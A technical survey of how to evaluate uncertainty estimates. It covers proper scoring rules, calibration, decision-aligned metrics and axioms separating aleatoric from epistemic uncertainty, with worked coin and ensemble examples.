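C has the best Brier score, B has the best AUROC, and A and C tie on ECE. B's resolution is as high as it can be with six right answers out of ten, but its overconfidence in the wrong answers raises its Brier score by more than the resolution lowers it. The repair that changes B's confidences to 1 and 0 reduces both its reliability term and its Brier score to 0.

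The argument for putting ranking first also supports resolution more than it supports AUROC. D separates right answers from wrong ones completely but in reverse order, so its resolution is the highest possible even though its AUROC is 0. For someone who has labelled data and plans to recalibrate, resolution is therefore a better basis for comparison than the total score.

A forecaster can have a lower Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. Foster and Hart's miscalibrated forecaster says 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day, which gives a Brier score of 0.0625. Their calibrated forecaster always says 50% and has a score of 0.25.

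Comparisons between systems need more care because the third term changes with accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than C's, but its confidence can't help anyone find an error. The total score is a reasonable way to choose between systems, but uncertainty measures should be compared on the same answers.

Evaluators can compute the total score without bins, but splitting it into parts requires grouping answers that have the same confidence, which brings back the binning problem.

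### Refinement

Resolution measures the spread between groups in squared units, which is only one of many possible measures. In 1983 Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg proposed a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of score. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who sees only the first one's forecasts could produce forecasts that behave like the second one's, randomizing if necessary. Anyone who has C's confidences can imitate A by always saying 0.6, but A's forecasts don't contain enough information to reproduce C's. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that the more refined forecaster does at least as well on every proper score.

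Many pairs of forecasters can't be compared in this way. Suppose a fifth measure, E, gives a confidence of 0 to answer 10, which is wrong, and 2/3 to the other nine, of which six are right. E is calibrated, like C. E identifies one certain error, while C divides the answers into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. Neither measure's confidences can be reproduced from the other's. Both have a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of exactly 0.20. The log score is slightly better for E, at 0.573 against 0.587, so the choice between C and E depends on which proper score someone uses.

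### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Some philosophers hold that closeness to the truth is the basic aim of belief, and that a scoring rule should measure it. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get is either right or wrong, but an estimate can be more or less accurate. If the player gets five hits, an estimate of three is better than an estimate of two. On this view, rational people try to make their degrees of belief as accurate as they can.

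Joyce uses this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.2 that it won't. The average Brier penalty over the two statements is 0.10 if it rains and 0.50 if it doesn't. With degrees of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalties would be 0.09 and 0.49, so the original beliefs are less accurate whether or not it rains. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proved that, under the Brier score, any beliefs that violate the laws are less accurate in every possible outcome than some alternative that obeys them. Joyce extended the result to a wider class of inaccuracy measures.

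Van Fraassen had tried to derive the laws of probability from calibration. Joyce replies that calibration isn't a reasonable measure of accuracy. For example, in Foster and Hart's comparison of two forecasters, forecasts of 75% and 25% are each closer to the truth than 50% would be, but they have a worse ECE, 0.25 compared with 0 for always forecasting 50%. In the Brier decomposition, calibration is only one of the things that affect accuracy.

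The main objection is that the choice of score needs its own defence. De Finetti's argument imagined a miser who pays the penalties in money and so wants to minimise them under any rule. As Joyce acknowledges, a believer has no such reason unless the rule measures inaccuracy. Joyce therefore proposed six axioms for a measure of inaccuracy. Patrick Maher argued in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002) that two of these axioms are implausible and that Joyce's argument fails without them. Joyce later accepted that some of the original axioms lacked a good justification.

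The later defence relies on what philosophers call immodesty. If a score makes someone with a clearly reasonable belief expect a different belief to be more accurate, that person has a reason to distrust their own. The fair die is such a case, and it counts against the plain distance |p − x|, which Maher had defended as a measure of accuracy. The Brier and log scores both pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* presents Joyce's original constraints and a later characterisation by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew. Joyce leaves open whether accuracy about informative or important statements should count for more. The accuracy view gives a good reason to want more than calibration, but it doesn't settle whether C or E is better.

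### Every proper score averages over error costs

A user's costs can settle it. Suppose someone has to rely on each answer or decline it. Relying on a wrong answer costs c, declining a right one costs 1 − c, and the other two results cost nothing. With c = 0.9, relying on a wrong answer is nine times as costly as declining a right one. The best policy is to rely on an answer when its probability of being right is above c. Users who take each measure at face value have these average losses per answer:

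| c | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

E is better than C when c is below 0.5 and worse when c is between 0.5 and 0.8. Above 0.8 they tie, because users of either measure decline everything. B is the worst of the four at 0.7 but perfect at 0.95, which falls between its two confidence values.

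Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is an average of such losses over all values of c, with some weighting w(c). For a right answer with confidence p, the user loses 1 − c whenever c is at least p. For a wrong one, the user loses c whenever c is below p. With a constant weight of 2, the totals are

right answer: ∫ 2(1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²
wrong answer: ∫ 2c dc from 0 to p = p²,

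which is the Brier score. Other metrics correspond to other weightings:

- log score: w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1
- Brier score: w(c) = 2 for every c
- accuracy: all the weight at c = 0.5, where the two errors are equally costly

Accuracy here means the share of cases where the stated probability is on the correct side of 0.5. It isn't strictly proper, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

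Joyce lists the same two functions for the Brier and log scores in a discussion unrelated to costs. So when a philosopher chooses between these scores as measures of inaccuracy, the choice is mathematically equivalent to deciding how much weight to give each kind of user.

Conversely, Kleinberg and colleagues show that any decision problem produces a proper score. The user takes the action that looks best given the forecast, and the forecaster is scored by the resulting loss. The user's average loss is lowest when the forecast is the true probability, so the forecaster has no reason to misreport it.

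### Decision-alignment

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, use this connection to test metrics. They start from a family of decision problems, such as the choice above for every possible c, and write U_c for the user's utility. A metric M, with lower values better, is decision-aligned with the family if some weighting w makes

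h(M) = −∫ U_c w(c) dc

true for all possible predictions, where h is a strictly increasing function that may depend on the outcomes. They prove an equivalent condition that is easier to picture: M must put any two sets of predictions in the same order as their average utility under w, and must tie them exactly when their average utilities are equal.

The log score, the Brier score and accuracy meet this condition for yes-or-no decisions, with the weightings listed above. ECE and the ranking metrics don't meet it under any weighting. When a user's total loss is the sum of a separate loss for each case, the other predictions can't affect whether changing one prediction helps the user, but they can affect whether the change improves ECE. Suppose a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer's confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.55. ECE worsens from 0 to 0.05 if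 the wrong answer's confidence is 0.55, but improves from 0.05 to 0 if it is 0.45. A user with c = 0.5 benefits in both cases, because they rely on a right answer that they would otherwise have declined.

AUROC has a similar problem. Raising the confidence of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8 improves AUROC if a wrong answer has confidence 0.7, but doesn't change it if all the wrong answers are below 0.6. A user with c = 0.75 gains in both cases.

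This result covers only decisions made case by case. Someone who picks the k most promising items from a long list needs them in the right order, and Schneider and colleagues prove that the Brier and log scores fail for this task, as do ECE, AUROC and AURC. The proof uses a dataset in which no item is worth picking, so every selection has a utility of zero while the metrics still vary. The counterexample is valid, but the criterion is strict, because a single misordering disqualifies a metric, however rarely it would occur in practice.

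Schneider and colleagues also object that the metrics that pass have "pathological" weightings. They call a weighting pathological if it puts all the weight on one value, expresses no information, or puts unlimited weight on extreme costs, where uncertainty matters least.

Their alternative is to choose a family of decisions and a plausible weighting first, then use the resulting average loss as the metric, which they call a prior-weighted utility metric. For yes-or-no decisions, they have in mind cases such as whether to treat a patient, where c is the loss from treating a healthy person and 1 − c is the loss from missing a disease. They weight c by the Beta(2, 10) distribution, which is proportional to c(1 − c)⁹ and peaks at c = 0.1. About 90% of the weight falls between c = 0.364, where missing a disease is 1.7 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, and c = 0.033, where it is 29 times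 as bad. A metric built this way is both decision-aligned and proper. The idea of using Beta weightings for such decisions comes from earlier work by Andreas Buja and colleagues.

### How closely the metrics follow utility

Schneider and colleagues trained ten classifiers, from logistic regression to transformers, on each of five public datasets. They ranked the classifiers by each metric and by the utility of the resulting decisions, then compared each metric's ranking with the utility ranking using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the median τ over 100 repetitions for yes-or-no decisions.

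| Dataset | Prior-weighted | Log | Brier | ECE | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Heart disease | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ionosphere | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Mushroom | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.38 |
| Sonar | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The prior-weighted metric did best on all five, but partly because the costs for the test decisions came from the same Beta distribution that defines the metric. On the bank data, AURC and AUROC tracked utility more closely than the log and Brier scores did, even though only the latter two are decision-aligned. Decision alignment is therefore a poor guide to how well a metric will do on a particular dataset.

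The results for other tasks were mixed. When the task was to make a numerical prediction or abstain, the matching prior-weighted metric had the highest median on all five regression datasets, with medians between 0.33 and 0.92, while the log score's medians ranged from −0.48 to 0.81. When the task was to pick the top few items with a classifier, the matching metric had the highest median on only three of five datasets, and its median on the ionosphere data was −0.11.

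The researchers also tested the metric with the wrong weighting by moving the peak of the test costs from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 while keeping the metric the same. Its agreement with utility fell somewhat, but it was still among the best metrics even at 0.9. Accuracy agreed better with utility when the peak was at 0.5, as expected from its weighting.

Three case studies used payoffs that didn't come from the metrics' own weightings. In the first, a Belgian wind farm decided a day ahead how much electricity to sell, with penalties for delivering too much or too little. The two prior-weighted metrics had a median τ of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for mean squared error, −0.16 for the log score and −0.24 for ECE. But the 5th–95th percentile range included zero for every metric, and for the prior-weighted ones it ran from −0.16 to 0.38 and from −0.11 to 0.42. This is weak evidence for the paper's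 claim that their agreement with utility was stable and positive. In the other two studies, the metric that best matched the task came first for approving credit and second for choosing loans on a peer-to-peer lending site.

### Who knows the costs?

Sometimes an evaluator knows the costs for each case. In the credit study, lending to someone who defaults costs 75% of the credit line, and refusing a good customer costs the lost profit. The evaluator can then compute the loss directly and doesn't need a weighting. A prior-weighted metric is most useful when people know the costs only roughly. Schneider and colleagues ask for a single comparison of costs, such as "missing a disease is about ten times as bad as treating a healthy person", and a judgment about how firm it is, which seems reasonable to ask of a hospital.

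It is harder for the designers of a general benchmark, whose users may have opposite needs. Beta(2, 10) assumes that failing to act is the expensive mistake. For someone deciding whether to rely on a system's answer, the expensive mistake is usually acting on a wrong one, which calls for the mirror image, Beta(10, 2), with its peak at 0.9. In the running example this reverses the order of C and E:

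| Score (lower is better) | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Log | 0.587 | 0.573 |
| Beta(2, 10) | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| Beta(10, 2) | 0.086 | 0.095 |

Schneider and colleagues warn that someone could choose a weighting to favour a particular model. They recommend fixing the weighting in advance, stating it openly, checking at least one alternative, and reporting metrics for at least two kinds of decision alongside the usual metrics.

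"Pathological" seems too strong for the Brier score, since a constant weighting is sensible for someone who doesn't know whether users will fear false alarms or missed cases, as benchmark designers often don't. The log score's weighting might suit someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the cost ratio, because it gives the same total weight to ratios between 1:1 and 10:1 as to those between 10:1 and 100:1. Its total weight is infinite, but the losses at stake shrink toward the extremes, so the score is infinite only for someone who was certain and wrong. The criticism is stronger for accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad for everyone.

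Another option is to skip the weighting and plot the loss against c, which forecasters call a Murphy diagram, using losses like those in the table for A, B, C and E. If one measure's curve is never above another's, it does at least as well on every proper score, and users don't need to agree on c. If the curves cross, as they do for C and E, the plot shows which users should prefer which measure. The plot should probably come first when there are only a few methods, but a benchmark with dozens may still need a single number.

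The costs of errors can also affect which uncertainty measure to use. *ECUASₙ* (2026) proposes a family of proper scores for systems that may reject a case. The best policy is to find the answer with the lowest expected cost and accept it if that cost is below a threshold, so this expected cost is the uncertainty measure. If all errors cost the same, it is equivalent to the maximum-confidence baseline. The baseline is the wrong measure if, for example, mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one is much worse than the reverse error, even when the probabilities are exactly right.

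### Protecting users whose costs nobody knows

Kleinberg and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows nothing about the users' costs and wants to avoid harming any of them. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half the days are wet, and a forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right on 80% of both wet and dry days. The Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always reporting the base rate of 50%. Suppose also that a user bets on the weather each day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and a bet against rain has the opposite payoffs. A user who trusts the base rate always bets on rain and gains 0.4 a day on average. A user who trusts the forecaster gains only 0.3, because it rains on a fifth of the days with a 0% forecast, and the bet against rain then loses 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a similar failure is possible with any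 bounded proper score.

Calibration prevents this, since a small ECE limits how much anyone can lose by trusting the forecasts. But a small ECE isn't necessary to limit those losses. As in the earlier two-input example, moving forecasts of 50% toward the truth by 0.001 can raise ECE from 0 to almost 0.5, but no user is noticeably worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define the U-calibration error as the largest regret under any bounded proper score. Regret is how much worse the forecasts do than always forecasting the base rate. For yes-or-no events, evaluators can estimate the error within a factor of two by checking only the scores that correspond to a single threshold. In the running example, B most harms the user whose c is just below 0.9. This user relies on all ten answers and loses 0.36 per answer, but would decline them all and lose only 0.06 per answer if they used the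 base rate of 0.6.

U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Over T days, any forecaster's total calibration error grows at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised procedure whose expected U-calibration error grows only as √T. With more than two outcomes, a forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error, and with four or more, no simple family of threshold scores is enough.

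*Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a forecasting procedure is calibrated exactly when every decision maker has no regret. This only seems to contradict the claim that calibration isn't necessary, because the paper uses a different sense of regret. It defines regret as how much worse users do by taking the forecasts at face value than by making the best possible use of them. Users who took each slightly altered 50% at face value have a lot of regret by this standard, because someone who learned what each one meant could have predicted the weather perfectly.

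Neither kind of guarantee helps much in choosing between good measures. A, C and E are all calibrated, so all three have a U-calibration error of zero, although A can't identify a single wrong answer. Similarly, Schneider and colleagues note that when two models meet the same approximate guarantee, the difference in their usefulness may be smaller than the guarantee's tolerance, in which case the guarantee can't rank them.

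## Axioms for separating ignorance from chance

Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a 50% chance, and their forecasts would then get the same calibration, AUROC and Brier score. Both people face aleatoric uncertainty because tosses are random, but only the second also has epistemic uncertainty, most of which they could remove by watching a thousand tosses.

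Separating ignorance from chance can help people decide what to do about a doubtful prediction. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Sale, Hofman and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to recognise three kinds of cancer on body scans. On one scan, the ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. That suggests asking doctors to label more scans of only those two cancers.

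We can represent the two people's beliefs as second-order distributions, which are distributions over the coin's probability of heads, θ. The person who knows the coin is fair puts all their belief on θ = 0.5. The person who knows nothing might spread their belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. A third person, who knows the coin has either two heads or two tails with equal probability, splits their belief equally between θ = 1 and θ = 0. The average of θ is 0.5 in all three cases.

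### The entropy split

The standard method takes the entropy of the average prediction as the total uncertainty and divides it in two. Write θ_y for the probability of outcome y, and put a bar over it for its average under the belief. Then

H(θ̄) = −Σ θ̄_y ln θ̄_y
= −E[Σ θ_y ln θ̄_y]
= E[−Σ θ_y ln θ_y] + E[Σ θ_y ln(θ_y/θ̄_y)].

The second line replaces the first θ̄_y with the average of θ_y, and the third adds and subtracts ln θ_y. The first term of the result is the average entropy, the uncertainty about the toss that would remain, on average, if we knew the bias. It serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The other term is the mutual information between the bias and the toss, which is how much knowing one would reduce our uncertainty about the other, on average. It serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. With natural logarithms, both terms are in nats, and one bit is about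 0.693 nats.

| Belief about the bias | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 |

In practice, people often treat the networks in an ensemble as samples from the belief. This is a rough approximation, because the compute needed for training usually limits an ensemble to five or ten networks. If an ensemble has two networks, and they give heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the total uncertainty is 0.693, the average entropy is 0.325 and the mutual information is 0.368.

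### Six axioms

Nobody can observe the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, so some researchers list properties that any sensible measure should have and check measures against them. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed six such properties. Let Q be a belief about the probabilities, and let TU, AU and EU be the measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

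- A0: TU(Q), AU(Q) and EU(Q) are never negative. It makes no sense to have less than no uncertainty.
- A1: EU(Q) = 0 if Q puts everything on one value of θ. Someone who knows the bias has nothing left to learn about it.
- A2: EU and TU are at their maximum when Q is uniform. A uniform belief is meant to represent complete ignorance.
- A3: If Q′ is a mean-preserving spread of Q, then EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) and TU(Q′) ≥ TU(Q). The strict version replaces ≥ with >. A more scattered belief should not count as better informed.
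- A4: If Q′ is Q moved closer to the centre without changing shape, then AU(Q′) ≥ AU(Q) and TU(Q′) ≥ TU(Q), again with a strict version. Tosses of a nearly fair coin are harder to predict.
- A5: If Q′ is Q moved anywhere without changing shape, then EU(Q′) = EU(Q). How much someone knows should depend on how narrow their belief is, and not on where it lies.

A mean-preserving spread adds zero-mean noise to every possible value of θ. For example, it could turn a firm belief that θ is 0.5 into an even split between 0.4 and 0.6.

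The list adapts older axioms for credal sets, which represent ignorance as a set of unweighted probability distributions. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) reviews these older axioms. They require a measure to be non-negative, to be largest for complete ignorance, to change continuously, never to fall when the set grows, and to equal Shannon entropy when the set contains one distribution. The uncertainty of a pair of outcomes may not exceed the sum of their separate uncertainties, and must equal that sum if the outcomes are independent. A2 and A3 resemble the rules about complete ignorance and growing sets. The rules about pairs come from Shannon's theory of communication, and Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that they matter much for prediction.

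### Two violations

Wimmer and colleagues showed that mutual information violates A2. The uniform belief scores 0.193 nats, while the belief about the joke-shop coin scores 0.693, the highest value possible for two outcomes, even though the coin's owner knows that every toss will come out the same way. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

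Mutual information also breaks A5. The beliefs that run from 0.45 to 0.85 and from 0.3 to 0.7 are equally wide, but mutual information is 0.030 nats for the first and 0.027 for the second. The paper prints a larger gap, 0.08 against 0.04 bits, but integrating directly gives 0.043 against 0.039 bits. The paper is correct that the value falls, although one might expect it to rise because the second belief is centred on the least predictable coin.

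The reason is that for a fairly narrow belief,

EU ≈ Var(θ) / (2θ̄(1 − θ̄)),

so the same spread counts for more near 0 or 1. That isn't obviously a fault. An engineer who doesn't know whether a dam has a 0.1% or a 4.1% chance of failing has a more serious gap in their knowledge than one who is unsure whether a coin's bias is 48% or 52%. A5 suits people who care about absolute differences in probability, and mutual information suits those who care about ratios.

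Wimmer and colleagues also claimed that mutual information breaks A3, but this appears to be a mistake. Their example changes the average of θ from 0.7 to 0.5, so it isn't a mean-preserving spread. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on the original paper, proved in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that mutual information never falls under such a spread. Total entropy does break the strict version of A3, because it depends only on the average prediction, which the spread leaves unchanged.

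More seriously, A2 conflicts with the strict version of A3. If we start with a uniform belief and replace each value of θ with 1 with probability θ and with 0 otherwise, we get the joke-shop belief. The average doesn't change, so this is a mean-preserving spread. Strict A3 therefore requires the joke-shop belief to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one, but under A2 no belief can have more. The weak version of A3 avoids the contradiction only if the two beliefs have equal epistemic uncertainty. Capping the variance of θ at 1/12, its value for the uniform belief, would make them equal. For a coin, this capped variance satisfies every axiom about epistemic uncertainty except strict A3, but it's hard to see why anyone would prefer it to the variance itself.

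### Variance, distance and sets

The variance-based measures start from a similar identity, the law of total variance. For a coin it is

θ̄(1 − θ̄) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance of θ is the epistemic part. With more than two classes, we sum each measure over the classes. Shifting a belief doesn't change its variance, so A5 holds. These measures also satisfy A0, A1, A4 and the strict A3 for epistemic uncertainty. They satisfy A2 only for total uncertainty, because of the conflict described above. Sale and colleagues call A2 controversial and hard to satisfy.

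A second 2023 paper with the main title *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues) instead defines epistemic uncertainty as the distance from a belief to the nearest belief with no epistemic uncertainty. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one belief into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. For a coin, the epistemic uncertainty is the average distance between θ and its median.

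| Belief about the bias | Mutual information | Variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

Both alternatives repair A5 but still give the joke-shop belief the highest score. The distance paper proves that its measures meet all nine of its own axioms, but these differ from the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues. The paper's list requires total uncertainty to be highest for a uniform belief and, among beliefs that leave nothing to chance, epistemic uncertainty to be highest for an even split between certain outcomes. Yusuf Sale and Eyke Hüllermeier worked on both lists, so even people who favour axioms have not settled which belief represents the most ignorance.

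Credal sets avoid this particular dispute. For a coin, a credal set is an interval [a, b] of possible biases, and complete ignorance is [0, 1], the largest interval there is. Hüllermeier and colleagues propose

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a),

where the left side is the total, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the width of the interval is the epistemic part. A coin known to be fair has a total of 0.5 and a completely unknown coin has a total of 1, so the measure separates the two people from the start of this section. The older measure of total uncertainty, the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, gives both coins the same value. The price is that intervals carry no weights, so the joke-shop coin also gets [0, 1], and its owner counts as completely ignorant.

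### When the outcome is a number

The axioms need changing for quantities such as temperature because there is no uniform distribution over an unlimited range. In *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) consider beliefs about the parameters of a forecast distribution, such as its mean and variance. They keep A0 and require epistemic uncertainty to be zero exactly when the belief puts all its probability on one set of parameter values. They no longer require epistemic uncertainty to be highest for the uniform belief. Instead, a belief with infinite variance must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as any other, and one with zero variance must have the least. They also add an axiom that when the parameters are known, a forecast distribution with a larger variance must have at least as much aleatoric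 uncertainty as one with a smaller variance.

Entropy fails even A0 here. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) points out that the entropy of a continuous quantity has no lower limit and depends on how the quantity is expressed. A Gaussian forecast of a river's level with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres has an entropy of 3.03 nats in centimetres and −1.58 nats in metres. The problem affects the total and the aleatoric part but not the mutual information, which doesn't depend on the units.

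Variance has a different weakness. For an ensemble, the epistemic part is the variance of the networks' mean predictions, which ignores differences in their spread. Suppose two networks both predict a mean of 20 degrees, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 10. The variance-based measure puts their epistemic uncertainty at zero, even though their predictions differ greatly. The entropy-based formula that Bülte and colleagues give for ensembles puts it at 0.81 nats.

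### Should the parts add up?

Both splits make total uncertainty the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Wimmer and colleagues object that this can't be right for someone who has seen no data, because both total and epistemic uncertainty should then be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, although the coin may well be fair. The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is therefore at best a lower bound on the real amount of chance. Mutual information avoids this problem only because it is so low for the uniform belief.

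Their experiments show a related problem. They trained two kinds of model on growing shares of two image collections, from 1% to 100%. The randomness in the images was the same throughout, so with an additive split they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise toward the true value as the epistemic part shrank. In three of the four cases it instead started high and fell. The estimate is an entropy averaged using the model's own weighting of the possible outcome probabilities, so a model trained on little data also gives a poor estimate of chance.

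In the 2024 paper on cancer scans, Sale and colleagues give a good defence of adding the parts. Suppose someone must predict the next toss and is penalised for inaccuracy. Total uncertainty is the expected penalty for the best prediction based on the belief alone. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected penalty if the predictor learns θ first. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, or how much learning θ reduces the expected penalty. Using the log score as the penalty gives the entropy split, and using squared error gives the variance split.

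This is also a reply to the first violation. Learning which joke-shop coin one holds removes the whole penalty of 0.693. Learning the bias of a completely unknown coin removes only 0.193 on average, because the bias may turn out to be near 0.5, which leaves the toss almost as unpredictable as before. So mutual information orders the two beliefs correctly for someone who only wants to predict the next toss, but it is less suitable for a scientist who wants to know θ for its own sake.

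### Replies to the axiomatic approach

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) take the idea of a penalty further in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They argue that researchers should choose a model and a strictly proper loss, then derive uncertainty measures from that choice, instead of defining the measures first and then arguing over axioms for them.

The derivation scores the true probabilities p against outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions. Write q for the prediction of a randomly chosen network and q̄ for the average prediction. The expected loss then has three parts:

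B(q̄, p) + E[B(q, q̄)] + E[H(q)].

B and H are the divergence and entropy that correspond to the chosen loss. The last two terms are the familiar epistemic and aleatoric measures. The first term, which Alamri and colleagues call grounding, is the gap between the average prediction and reality, and normally nobody can compute it. If every network in an ensemble is certain of the same wrong answer, the last two terms are zero and the first is large, which no axiom about beliefs alone would reveal.

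On this account, whether A5 holds depends on the choice of loss. It holds for squared error but not for the log score. Arguing about the loss seems better than arguing about the axiom directly, because people can relate a loss to the consequences of their decisions more easily than they can judge whether epistemic uncertainty "should" change when a belief moves. But the approach covers only ignorance that makes predictions worse, and it doesn't settle which loss to use. Users whose errors have different consequences will disagree about that, as they do about proper scores.

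Alamri and colleagues describe two other positions. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) hold that a division into two kinds is too coarse to cover everything people want to know. They start from the expected loss of the best action, calculated from a model's probabilities, and ask how much further data would be expected to reduce it. The answer depends on which data are added, so the reducible part isn't fixed. Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the two-way division and attribute its apparent failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". The conflict between A2 and A3 gives this some support, because it comes from representing ignorance with a uniform distribution and doesn't arise with an interval of probabilities. But credal sets haven't produced an entirely satisfactory split either. Hüllermeier and colleagues note that every attempt to extend Shannon's entropy to measure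 the aleatoric part of a credal set has violated some important property.

### Uncertainty that more data can't remove

The replies so far concern how to measure epistemic uncertainty, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes its usual definition. A widely cited 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Young proves that this definition and the mutual-information measure can't both be right.

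The proof uses an example with two regions, which one can picture as two machines that show heads or tails.

1. The first machine tosses a fair coin every time.
2. The second machine shows the same face every time. Someone chose that face in advance with a fair toss.
3. All the training data come from the first machine.
4. The task is to predict what the second machine will show.

The prediction is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew the chosen face could predict perfectly, so the average entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.693 nats. According to the measure, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. But tosses from the first machine contain no information about the second machine's face, so a million more of them would leave the uncertainty unchanged. According to the definition, then, none of it is epistemic and it would have to be aleatoric, even though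 a single look at the second machine would remove it.

This example uses the belief about the joke-shop coin. Young adds a description of how the data arise, which a second-order distribution doesn't contain. Two people can hold the same belief about the next toss, but more of the same data may help only one of them.

One can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not by more of the same. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction but says it also abandons the definition people use. Researchers often validate an epistemic measure by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and systems that choose their own training data often respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more from the same source. The proof therefore undermines these practices more than the concept. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the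 same data would remove, and uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove.

The example is extreme, but nearby cases behave much the same way. Suppose one training toss in a million comes from the second machine. Enough data would reveal that machine's face, but after a thousand tosses the expected uncertainty is still 99.9% of its starting value.

New data can even raise the mutual information. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight, and the task is to predict the second. Knowing the first coin wouldn't help, so the mutual information between them is zero. If a sensor reports that the coins match, knowing the first would reveal the second, and the mutual information rises to 0.693. The total uncertainty about the second coin is unchanged, but the sensor's report has turned it from aleatoric to epistemic.

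### Why training doesn't reward honest ignorance

An uncertainty measure can only be as good as the belief it is applied to. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues (2022) that minimising a loss does not give a model an incentive to produce honest second-order distributions, even though proper scores reward honest probabilities.

If the loss is the log score of the average prediction, the fair coin, the unknown coin and the joke-shop coin all receive a penalty of 0.693, because the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 for each. An honest belief then scores no better than a dishonest one. If the loss is instead the log score averaged over the model's belief about the bias, a uniform belief receives a penalty of exactly 1 whichever way the coin lands, while a firm belief in 0.5 receives 0.693. A model that is ignorant of the bias would therefore lower its loss by reporting certainty that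 the coin is fair.

Young found that ensembles can lose their epistemic uncertainty in a similar way. In a noisier version of the example, the second machine shows its chosen face 90% of the time, and the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Young trained groups of eight small networks with the log score on simulated versions of this problem. An accurate ensemble would contain some networks that predict 0.1 and others that predict 0.9, but the best single prediction is 0.5, so every network moved toward it. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed the same.

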